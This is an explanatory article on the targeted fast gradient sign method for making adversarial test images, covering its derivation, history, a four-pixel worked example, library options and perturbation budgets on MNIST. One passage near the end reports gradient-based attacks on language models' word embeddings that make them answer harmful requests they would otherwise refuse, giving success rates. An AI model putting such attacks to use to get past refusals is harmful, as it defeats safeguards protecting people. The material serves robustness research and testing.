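# The targeted fast gradient sign method: making adversarial test images for image classifiers

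## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

The targeted fast gradient sign method alters an image to make a neural network assign it to a wrong class chosen in advance. In a single step, it raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount. A handwritten 7 altered this way still looks like a 7 to a person, though greyer and noisier, but the network may label it a 3. The method is a variant of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2014 and is designed to produce any wrong answer rather than a particular one.

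The fast gradient sign method and its targeted version both make adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. Both methods use quantities that any trained classifier provides, so this section describes the classifier first.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs one number for each class. A greyscale pixel is a single number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. A colour pixel takes three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In a plain network, the list passes through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a set of constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and biases are the network's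 parameters, which are set during training and which FGSM does not change.

The last layer yields one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be of any size, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as C(x) = arg maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, where F is the whole network including softmax.

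Softmax probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, but a network is not necessarily right in 99% of the cases where it outputs 0.99. Adversarial examples often receive a very high probability for the wrong class.

### The loss and its two gradients

Training needs a measure of how far the output is from the right answer. The usual measure for classifiers is cross-entropy loss. For one image with one label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) writes it as J(X, y) = −log p(y|X) and omits the weights because an attack treats them as fixed. In the three-class example above, the loss is 0.41 if the label is the first class, 1.41 if it is the second and 2.41 if it is the third.

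The label in this formula does not have to be the true one, because anyone with the network's output can compute the loss for any class. The targeted method uses the loss for a wrong class, which falls as the network's probability for that class rises.

A gradient lists, for each number in a set, how fast the loss changes when that number increases slightly. In training, these numbers are the weights and biases, which the training procedure adjusts to reduce the loss on the true labels while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights and biases fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, so each entry gives the effect on the loss of making one pixel slightly brighter.

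The training gradient and the input gradient also differ in size. A network with a single layer from 784 pixels to 10 logits has 7,850 parameters, so its training gradient has 7,850 entries. Its input gradient has 784, one per pixel, and can be displayed as a picture. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, calls the input gradient a first-order description of how the model behaves near one input, in which large entries mark the elements that would affect the prediction if they changed. Backpropagation computes both gradients by working backwards through the layers from the loss. FGSM then keeps only the sign of each entry in the input gradient.

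### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The handwriting comes from employees of the US Census Bureau and American high-school students. Each digit is scaled to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, with its centre of mass at the middle of the larger frame, so most digits have a blank margin.

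Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced FGSM, that each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink". People can therefore read a digit through a lot of grey noise, and experiments on MNIST allow much larger changes than experiments on photographs.

Fashion-MNIST was released in 2017 as a harder replacement for MNIST, when the best networks already classified more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly. It contains 70,000 greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags from the online retailer Zalando. It has the same number of classes (ten), image size, file format and split between training and test images as MNIST, so code written for one set runs on the other without changes. The classes are less distinct than digits because shirts, pullovers and coats look much alike at this size. The garments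 also have mid-grey tones that MNIST mostly lacks.

Neither set is a serious test of a modern vision system, but both remain popular because a small network learns them within minutes and an experimenter can inspect the results by eye. *MiniFool* (2025), which proposes an attack that respects physical constraints on the data, uses MNIST as a preliminary test. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) attacks a compact network trained for only two passes through the MNIST training images. Papers on attacks also often use CIFAR-10, which has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

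### Adversarial examples, targets and distances

The direction of the change distinguishes an adversarial example from a noisy image. Kurakin and colleagues point out that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

Some papers, including *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use "adversarial image" for any image an attack produces, even if the network still classifies it correctly. Under a stricter definition, an altered image that doesn't change the network's answer is a failed attempt. Readers comparing counts of adversarial images between papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

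An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any class other than the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong class the attacker chose, called the target class. An MNIST image of a 7 has nine possible targets. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as strictly less powerful, since an attacker with a targeted attack can try every target and keep the image that needed the smallest change.

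The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters more when there are many classes. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which Kurakin and colleagues call an uninteresting mistake. Sometimes the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) gives the example of making a medical classifier put an image in the "diseased" class.

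"Changed slightly" also needs a definition. Most work measures the change with one of three norms, which are ways of reducing a list of pixel changes to a single number. The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the root. The max norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The three can rank the same changes very differently:

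| Change to a 28 by 28 image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten pixels change by 0.5 each | 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.1 each | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

FGSM limits the size of a perturbation using the max norm. The attacker sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel may change, but any number of pixels may change. By this measure, the last row of the table shows the smallest of the three changes, although it affects the whole image.

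None of these norms matches human vision well. Moving a digit one pixel to the side hardly alters what a person sees, but is a large change under all three. Carlini and Wagner accept that no distance metric captures perceptual similarity perfectly, and use these three because earlier attacks and defences did.

### What the attacker can see

Computing an input gradient requires the network's architecture and parameters. An attack that uses them is a white-box attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has no details of the model's internals.

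Some black-box attacks need only the network's output. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) demonstrates one on MNIST. The attack starts from a 6 that the network recognises and adds small random changes, step by step, to bring the picture closer to a chosen image of an 8 while still tricking the network. This takes many trials, and the book notes that gradient-based methods are more efficient.

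FGSM can also be used against a model whose weights are hidden, through a transferred attack. An adversarial example made on one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training images. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, run FGSM on it and submit the resulting images to the real target. Someone testing their own classifier usually doesn't need a transferred attack, because they already have the weights.

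### Where the method came from

The first attack on deep image classifiers was a targeted one. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network output a given class t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the problem they solved in practice: find the image x′, with all its pixels between 0 and 1, that minimises

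c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′, t)

The first term keeps the new image close to the original in the L2 norm, and the second moves the network's output towards t. The constant c sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, and had to repeat the search with different values of c to find the closest image that still fooled the network. The results were good, but the procedure was too slow for adversarial training, in which a network learns from fresh adversarial examples throughout its training.

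Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, published the fast gradient sign method in December 2014. They argued that neural networks behave largely linearly, so many tiny pixel changes that all push the output in the same direction add up to a large effect. If so, one gradient is enough to show which way to move each pixel, without a long search. Their method raises the loss for the true class and does not aim for a particular wrong class.

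Their illustration became the best-known picture in the field. It shows a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, the photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The value 0.007 is on GoogLeNet's internal scale, where it corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step is 1/255, or about 0.004. The attack was untargeted, so "gibbon" was not chosen in advance.

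In July 2016, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* returned to targeted attacks with a method that takes many small steps towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. In November, the same three researchers published the single-step version in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). They replace the true label in the FGSM formula with a target label and subtract the step instead of adding it. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper gives the same targeted formula and calls it simply the fast gradient sign method.

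### Names in use

No single name has won out, and a search for one of them will miss papers that use another:

- Targeted FGSM is the plainest name. Many papers treat it as one setting of FGSM, as *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) and *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (2026) both do.
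- tFGSM is the abbreviation that Hirano and Takemoto use.
- TGSM, for Targeted Gradient Sign Method, appears in Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, and in Ross's thesis of the following year.
- FGSM-T, as opposed to the untargeted FGSM-U, is the notation of *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019).
- One-step target class method is the name in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. That paper also has names for two special cases: "step l.l." aims at the class the network rates least likely, and "step rnd." aims at a random class.

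If a paper uses only the name "FGSM", the reader can tell from the formula which version it means. The targeted version has a minus sign in front of ε and uses the target label, while the original has a plus sign and uses the true label.

Targeted FGSM is no longer considered a strong attack, but in 2026 researchers use one-step attacks of this family as a baseline that takes little compute and as a quick source of altered test images. *Evasion Attacks*, for example, runs FGSM on MNIST as a simple comparison for projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps. Fox and colleagues describe projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

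## Building the targeted step

Given an image x, a target class t and a perturbation budget ε, the attacker looks for the image x′ within the budget that has the lowest loss for the target, J(x′, t). No formula gives the exact minimum for a network with several layers. FGSM therefore replaces the loss with a linear approximation around x and minimises that.

### From a linear approximation to the formula

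Write δ for the list of pixel changes, so that x′ = x + δ, and g for the gradient ∇J(x, t), which has one entry gᵢ for each of the n pixels. For small changes,

J(x + δ, t) ≈ J(x, t) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term does not depend on δ. Each of the others contains the change to a single pixel, so the attacker can pick the best change for each pixel without regard to the rest. If gᵢ is positive, brightening pixel i would raise the loss for the target, and the best move is to darken it by the full ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best move is to brighten it by the full ε. Both cases fit the expression δᵢ = −ε·sign(gᵢ), where the sign function gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. For the whole image this becomes

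x′ = x − ε·sign(∇J(x, t))

The change to pixel i lowers the approximate loss by ε|gᵢ|, so the predicted drop is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. An experimenter can compute this before running the new image through the network. If the real drop is much smaller, the loss curves noticeably over a distance of ε.

The size of gᵢ affects the predicted drop but not the step, because the max norm lets every pixel move by ε regardless of how much the others move. The L2 norm instead limits the combined change across all pixels, so the best change would be −ε·g/‖g‖₂, which moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry. Software libraries often offer both versions under the name "fast gradient method".

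Not every published formula for FGSM includes the sign function. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used attack library, gives the step as ε·∇J. Anyone who codes that formula literally gets a different attack, in which each pixel's change is proportional to the gradient.

### Keeping the pixels in range

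The formula can push a pixel outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so the last operation is to clip, setting every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. The clipped step is still optimal under the linear approximation. The approximation treats each pixel separately, so the best change is to move each pixel in the right direction until it reaches either the budget or the end of the range.

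Clipping reduces the predicted drop to the sum over all pixels of |gᵢ| times the distance pixel i moves after clipping. The reduction is large on MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1. A black background pixel can become brighter but not darker, so it stays black if its gradient entry is positive. With gradient signs split about evenly, roughly half the pixels contribute almost nothing to the drop.

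CleverHans' *attacks module* has an option, clip_grad, that ignores the gradient at any pixel already at the edge of the valid range if clipping would undo its step. Under the max norm, this doesn't change the final image. It matters under the L2 norm because all pixels share one perturbation budget, and those pixels would otherwise use up part of it.

Iterative attacks need a second kind of clipping because their small steps can add up to a change larger than ε. After each step, Kurakin and colleagues clip every pixel to within ε of its original value. Targeted FGSM takes a single step of size ε, so it only needs to clip pixels to the valid pixel range.

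Saving the result as an 8-bit file also rounds each pixel value to a multiple of 1/255. An ε of 0.1 equals 25.5 of these levels, so rounding turns it into 25 or 26. Choosing a multiple of 1/255 for ε avoids this.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The predicted drop is a sum over all pixels, which is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. They start with a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Adding ε·sign(w) to the image raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn if the n weights have an average magnitude of m. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

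Suppose the score is the target's logit minus the true class's logit, the image has 784 pixels, and the weights have an average size of 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92, which multiplies the odds of the target against the true class by about 50. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with weights of the same size the rise would be 192 times as large.

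Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the contributions mostly cancel. For 784 weights, all of size 0.05, the typical change in the score is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 1/28 of the change from the sign step.

Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast in training. Their maxout network, a type of network built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images made from MNIST at ε = 0.25. After training on images with random noise of ±ε in each pixel, the error rate on FGSM images was still 86.2%. Training on FGSM images instead reduced it to 17.9%.

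"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also argues that a sensible classifier should give two images the same label if every pixel differs by less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. A linear model cannot follow this rule when the images have enough pixels, because small differences that match the signs of its weights add up to a large change in its output.

Designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is linear on either side of zero. Networks that use an S-shaped function normally operate near the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a step derived for a linear model to work on deep networks too, and took its success as evidence for their explanation. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified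 99.9% of the FGSM images, only about ten percentage points more than the maxout network.

This evidence supports linearity only over short distances. Kurakin and colleagues ran targeted FGSM on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with the least likely class as the target. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% at ε = 2 and 27.2% at ε = 8, then rose slightly to 29.5% at ε = 16. In a linear model, equal steps in the same direction would have equal effects, so the network's response had evidently stopped being linear well before ε = 16.

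### The two-class case, where the step is exact

For one simple model the step is the best possible attack under the max norm. Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, with a single linear score w·x + b. It turns the score into a probability with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The loss for label y is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

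−y · σ(−y(w·x + b)) · w

The middle factor is a positive number that is the same for every pixel, so it cannot affect the signs. The sign pattern is −y·sign(w) for every image with label y, and it stays the same as the attack changes the image. The model gets the image right by a margin of y(w·x + b), and the attack lowers this margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No change within the budget can lower it more. Without clipping, the attack succeeds whenever that amount is larger than the margin.

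Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, so for almost every image the margin was smaller than a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights. The attack used one pattern for all the 3s and its negative for all the 7s. A person would not easily see how the pattern relates to either digit.

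The experiment used the untargeted formula, but with two classes the targeted formula gives the same image. There is only one wrong class, so raising the loss for the true class and lowering the loss for the other class require the same step. With three or more classes, the two methods can give different images.

### The gradient of a confident model

With more than two classes, the difference between the two methods shows up in the gradient of the softmax loss. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

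J(x, t) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − zₜ

and taking the gradient with respect to the pixels gives

∇J(x, t) = Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ − ∇zₜ

The sum is an average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the same gradient also equals the sum of pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇zₜ) over all classes k other than t. The step is meant to raise the target's logit relative to each rival's, with the most weight on the rivals to which the network currently assigns the highest probabilities.

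Suppose the network is almost certain of the true class y, so p_y is close to 1. The targeted gradient is then close to ∇z_y − ∇zₜ, which remains large however certain the network becomes. The untargeted gradient is the sum of pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇z_y) over the wrong classes. The probabilities in that sum add up to 1 − p_y, so this gradient shrinks towards zero as the network grows more certain.

In exact arithmetic the shrinking would not matter, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But computers round numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 becomes exactly 1, and the true class then contributes nothing to the untargeted gradient. If the other probabilities also round to zero, the whole gradient is zero and the attack returns the original image. Some software sets a stricter limit. Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, by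 default treats any gradient entry smaller than 0.000001 in magnitude as zero.

The targeted gradient doesn't have this problem at the start of the attack, when the network is confident in the right answer. It vanishes only when pₜ approaches 1, and by then the network already classifies the image as the target. However, when the network is confident in the right answer, the other wrong classes get almost no weight in the gradient, so the step does little to keep their scores from rising.

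### A worked example with four pixels

An invented classifier with four pixels and three classes is small enough to check by hand. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias:

| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |

The image is x = (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8), its true class is A and the target is B. The logit of A is 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 1.0. The logits of B and C are −1.0 and 0.1. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.649, 0.088 and 0.264, so the classifier correctly classifies the image as A.

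In a linear classifier the gradient of each logit is simply its row of weights. The first entry of the targeted gradient is therefore

0.649 × 2 + 0.088 × (−1) + 0.264 × (−2) − (−1) = 1.68

The same calculation for the other pixels gives the full gradient, (1.68, −2.21, 1.18, 1.56). Its signs are (+, −, +, +). The targeted step subtracts them, so it moves the pixels by ε·(−, +, −, −). With four values of ε, the results are:

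| ε | New image | Logits of A, B and C | Loss for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8) | 1.0, −1.0, 0.1 | 2.43 | A |
| 0.1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7) | 0.6, −0.5, 0.3 | 1.83 | A |
| 0.3 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5) | −0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.00 | C |
| 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | −0.6, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.75 | B |

At ε = 0.1 the attack fails and the classifier still answers A. At 0.3 it answers C, which is wrong but isn't the attacker's target, so the image counts towards the misclassification rate but not the target hit rate. At 0.4 it answers B, the target. The answer changes from A to C at ε = 0.15 and from C to B at about 0.37.

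The absolute gradient entries add up to 6.63, so the predicted drop in loss is 0.66 at ε = 0.1 and 2.65 at ε = 0.4. The actual drops are 0.60 and 1.69. The logits in this example change in proportion to ε, so the whole shortfall comes from the curvature of the softmax loss.

Class C is an obstacle because of the first pixel. Darkening that pixel lowers the logit of A and raises that of B, but it raises the logit of C twice as fast. The step still darkens it because the classifier initially gives A a much higher probability than C. Goodfellow and colleagues note that, with several classes, a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of all of them.

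At ε = 0.3, a smaller change to the first pixel would have made the classifier answer B. The image (0.82, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5) is within the budget and has logits of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.26, so B narrowly comes first. Yet its loss for B is 1.08, higher than the FGSM image's 1.00. The FGSM step did minimize the loss for B, since no image within the budget has a lower one, but minimizing the loss for a class does not guarantee that the classifier picks that class.

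The untargeted method moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient for A. That gradient is (−1.32, 0.79, 0.18, −0.44), so the step is ε·(−, +, +, −). It differs from the targeted step only in the third pixel, which becomes brighter instead of darker. Brightening this pixel raises the logit of C, the runner-up to A, and lowers that of B. The logits for A, B and C are −0.2, −0.1 and 1.3 at ε = 0.3, and −0.6, 0.2 and 1.7 at ε = 0.4. The classifier outputs C in both cases, by a larger margin at ε = 0.4.

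Multiplying all the weights and biases by ten makes the classifier more confident without changing the class it assigns to any image. The logits of the clean image become 10, −10 and 1, and the probability of A rises to 0.9999. The absolute values of the entries in the targeted gradient now add up to about 90, and those in the untargeted gradient to about 0.01. Both gradients keep their signs, so both attacks produce the same images as before. The formula that Papernot and colleagues print has no sign function, so in an untargeted attack with ε = 0.4 it would change no pixel by more than 0.002.

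If the factor were twenty instead of ten, at least three of the untargeted gradient's four entries would fall below Captum's default threshold, and the step would leave those pixels unchanged.

### Pseudocode and software

The whole method takes five lines:

```
function targeted_fgsm(model, x, t, eps):
    logits = model(x)                      # forward pass
    loss   = cross_entropy(logits, t)      # t is the target class
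    g      = gradient(loss, x)             # backward pass to the pixels
    return clip(x - eps * sign(g), 0, 1)
```

The targeted step does not use the true class, so the attack also runs on unlabeled images. An experimenter needs the true class only to check that t is a wrong answer and to count the results.

Library code often applies the minus sign at a different point in the calculation, with identical results. Torchattacks, a PyTorch collection of attacks, negates the loss and then adds the step. MindArmour, the security library for Huawei's MindSpore framework, negates the gradient before taking its sign.

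The libraries also differ in how the user specifies a target. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the user switches on targeted mode and passes the target classes in the argument that otherwise holds the true labels. The older CleverHans interface, written for TensorFlow 1, has a separate argument for the target. CleverHans has since moved to JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2. IRT SystemX's *advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans package* contains a PyTorch function that also uses a switch and requires the caller to choose both ε and the norm.

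Foolbox's FGSM class has one setting, for a random starting point, and its documentation lists no targeted option for that class. In an older version, the user passed Foolbox a separate object that defined success, such as TargetClass(22). The current iterative attack under the max norm takes ten steps of 0.2ε by default, and setting it to one step of size ε gives the FGSM step. Before using this for a targeted attack, a user should check that the installed version accepts a target.

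MATLAB users set the budget through a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. MathWorks' *Generate Untargeted and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Image Classification* demonstrates this on a photograph of a golden retriever with pixel values from 0 to 255. Untargeted FGSM with limits of ±1 makes the network classify the dog as a Saluki, another breed. For the targeted attack, the tutorial instead uses an iterative method with 30 steps and limits of ±5, which makes the network classify the dog as a great white shark.

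| Library | How to set a target | Default ε |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | targeted=True, target classes in y | 0.3 |
| CleverHans, older interface | target classes in y_target | 0.3 |
| IRT SystemX | targeted=True, target classes in y | none |
| MindSpore (MindArmour) | is_targeted=True, target classes in labels | 0.07 of the data range |
| Torchattacks | targeted mode | 8/255 |
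| Foolbox | no option listed for FGSM | none |
| MathWorks (MATLAB) | AdversarialLabel | limits set by the user |

The default budgets differ by a factor of almost ten, from about 0.03 to 0.3, so two runs of "FGSM with default settings" may be very different tests. A default also doesn't indicate the right ε for a given set of images. MindArmour multiplies its value by the width of the pixel range, so 0.07 means about 18 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes ε simply as the step size, and a step of 0.3 would be invisible on a scale of 0 to 255.

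Implementations also differ in how they clip pixel values. Torchattacks always clips to the range from 0 to 1, and MindArmour does so unless the user sets other bounds. The older CleverHans interface and the IRT SystemX function clip only if the user supplies the limits. Without clipping, an attack on MNIST can look more successful than it should, because it can lower black pixels below 0, the minimum for a valid image.

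The targeted switch is off by default in every library that has one. If a user enters the target classes but forgets to turn on the switch, the software treats those classes as the true labels and moves the image away from the target. In the four-pixel example, this mistake would make the classifier more confident in A.

MindArmour has a class for attacks that target the least likely label, but it only turns on the targeted mode, and the caller still has to find that label and pass it in. MATLAB's function returns an empty result if it finds no adversarial example, so an experimenter who counts only the returned images will overstate the success rate. The function also includes some randomness, and MathWorks warns that results may differ between runs.

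### Cost, and predicting the gradient

Targeted FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An iterative attack repeats both at every step. For ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the rule that Kurakin and colleagues use for their iterative attacks gives 20 steps, which takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM. Many images can go through the network together if it processes each one independently, because each image's gradient then depends only on its own loss. Averaging the loss over the batch shrinks every gradient by the same factor, which doesn't change the signs that FGSM uses.

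*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) removes the backward pass from the attack by estimating the gradient from values that the network computes in the forward pass. The method first runs ordinary forward and backward passes on a set of training inputs and records the values in one of the middle layers along with the true gradients. It then fits a linear regression to predict the direction of the gradient from those values. During the attack, it runs the network only up to that middle layer and takes an FGSM step with the signs of the predicted gradient. The targeted formula has a plus sign because it raises a score for the target instead of lowering a loss.

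The method was tested on language models, not image classifiers. The attack changed the lists of numbers that represent the words of a request, and it succeeded if the model answered a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. On Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, the number of attempts per second rose from 5.1 to 60.5, while the share that succeeded fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. The number of successful attacks per second therefore rose from 0.65 to 4.11, an increase of 532%.

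The loss of strength varies widely. The success rate fell only from 18.6% to 15.4% on Llama-2-7B, but from 22% to 4% on Qwen2.5-3B with a second set of requests. The method also suits single steps much better than iterative attacks. With ten steps on Qwen3-4B, attacks using exact gradients succeeded in 35.6% of cases and those using predicted gradients in 3.9%. Ciosek and colleagues attribute this gap to errors that build up from step to step.

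Training the predictor also takes time. In one experiment it took 159 to 260 seconds, and the method became faster overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked inputs. Each predictor works for one model, one layer and one kind of target, so changing any of them may require retraining. For a small MNIST network, whose backward pass takes very little time, computing the exact gradient is probably still better.

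## Setting the perturbation budget on MNIST and similar images

Targeted FGSM runs at any ε, so the experimenter has to choose one. The network still classifies the image correctly if ε is very small, and a wrong answer proves little if ε is so large that people cannot read the digit either. Most MNIST experiments use values between 0.1 and 0.3.

The published figures for these values come mainly from untargeted FGSM. A targeted attack often needs a larger ε, as in the four-pixel example, because the target class must score higher than the other wrong classes as well as the true one.

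### Budgets of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3

A budget of ε lets a black pixel rise to ε and a white pixel fall to 1 − ε. The contrast between ink and background starts at about 1 and can therefore shrink to 1 − 2ε. The table sets this contrast beside the accuracy of the compact network in *Evasion Attacks* under untargeted FGSM:

| ε | Lowest possible contrast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 98.63% |
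| 0.02 | 0.96 | 97.67% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 95.03% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 84.62% |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 60.20% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 27.89% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.72% |

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) makes the usual argument for 0.1, which is that people cannot perceive the change but it can still lower a network's accuracy significantly. Neither claim is certain on MNIST. A change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels out of 255, which a careful viewer can see against a plain black background, and the network in the table loses only 14 percentage points of accuracy.

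Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST. At that budget, their softmax classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong with an average confidence of 79.3%, and their maxout network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. They justify such a large budget by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially represent ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, as people do. A budget of 0.25 gives that range because each pixel can move up to 0.25 above or below its original value.

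At ε = 0.3 the contrast is still at least 0.4, and an undefended network can misclassify almost every image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that FGSM at this budget cut a normally trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The effect varies between networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports FGSM error rates from 64.7% to 92.4% on five undefended MNIST networks at the same budget.

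The amount of training data may matter too. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained a small fully connected network on only 1,000 MNIST images. FGSM reduced its accuracy from 89.3% to 29.6% at ε = 0.063 and to 3.8% at 0.125. The network in the table, trained on all 60,000 images, still had 84.62% accuracy at 0.10. A budget from another paper is therefore only a starting point for testing several values on one's own network.

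### How 0.3 became the convention

The value 0.3 was in use before Mądry and colleagues adopted it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers trained a substitute model on labels they obtained from MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, and ran FGSM on the substitute. At ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting MNIST images. The same paper tests larger budgets on a local network, finds little further gain above 0.4, and advises against going higher because people would notice the change.

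Mądry and colleagues then used 0.3 for all their main MNIST results, without giving a specific reason. They trained a network on adversarial examples from an iterative attack, and it kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack at ε = 0.3. They also released the code and invited others to attack the network. Anyone comparing a new attack or defence with theirs had to use the same budget. CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also default to 0.3.

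There is some evidence that 0.3 is close to the limit of this kind of training. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, without success above 0.3. Robustness also falls quickly beyond the budget used in training. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a network trained on FGSM images at 0.3 misclassified 0.91% of new FGSM images at the same budget and 29.56% at 0.4. Tests of a defended network should therefore include budgets above the one used in training.

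The firm upper limit on ε is 0.5. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier could label. They use this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Some later papers exceed the limit. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023), for example, tests budgets up to 1.50 and settles on 0.60. With pixels clipped between 0 and 1, any ε above 1 gives the same image as ε = 1, because every pixel with a non-zero gradient has already reached black or white.

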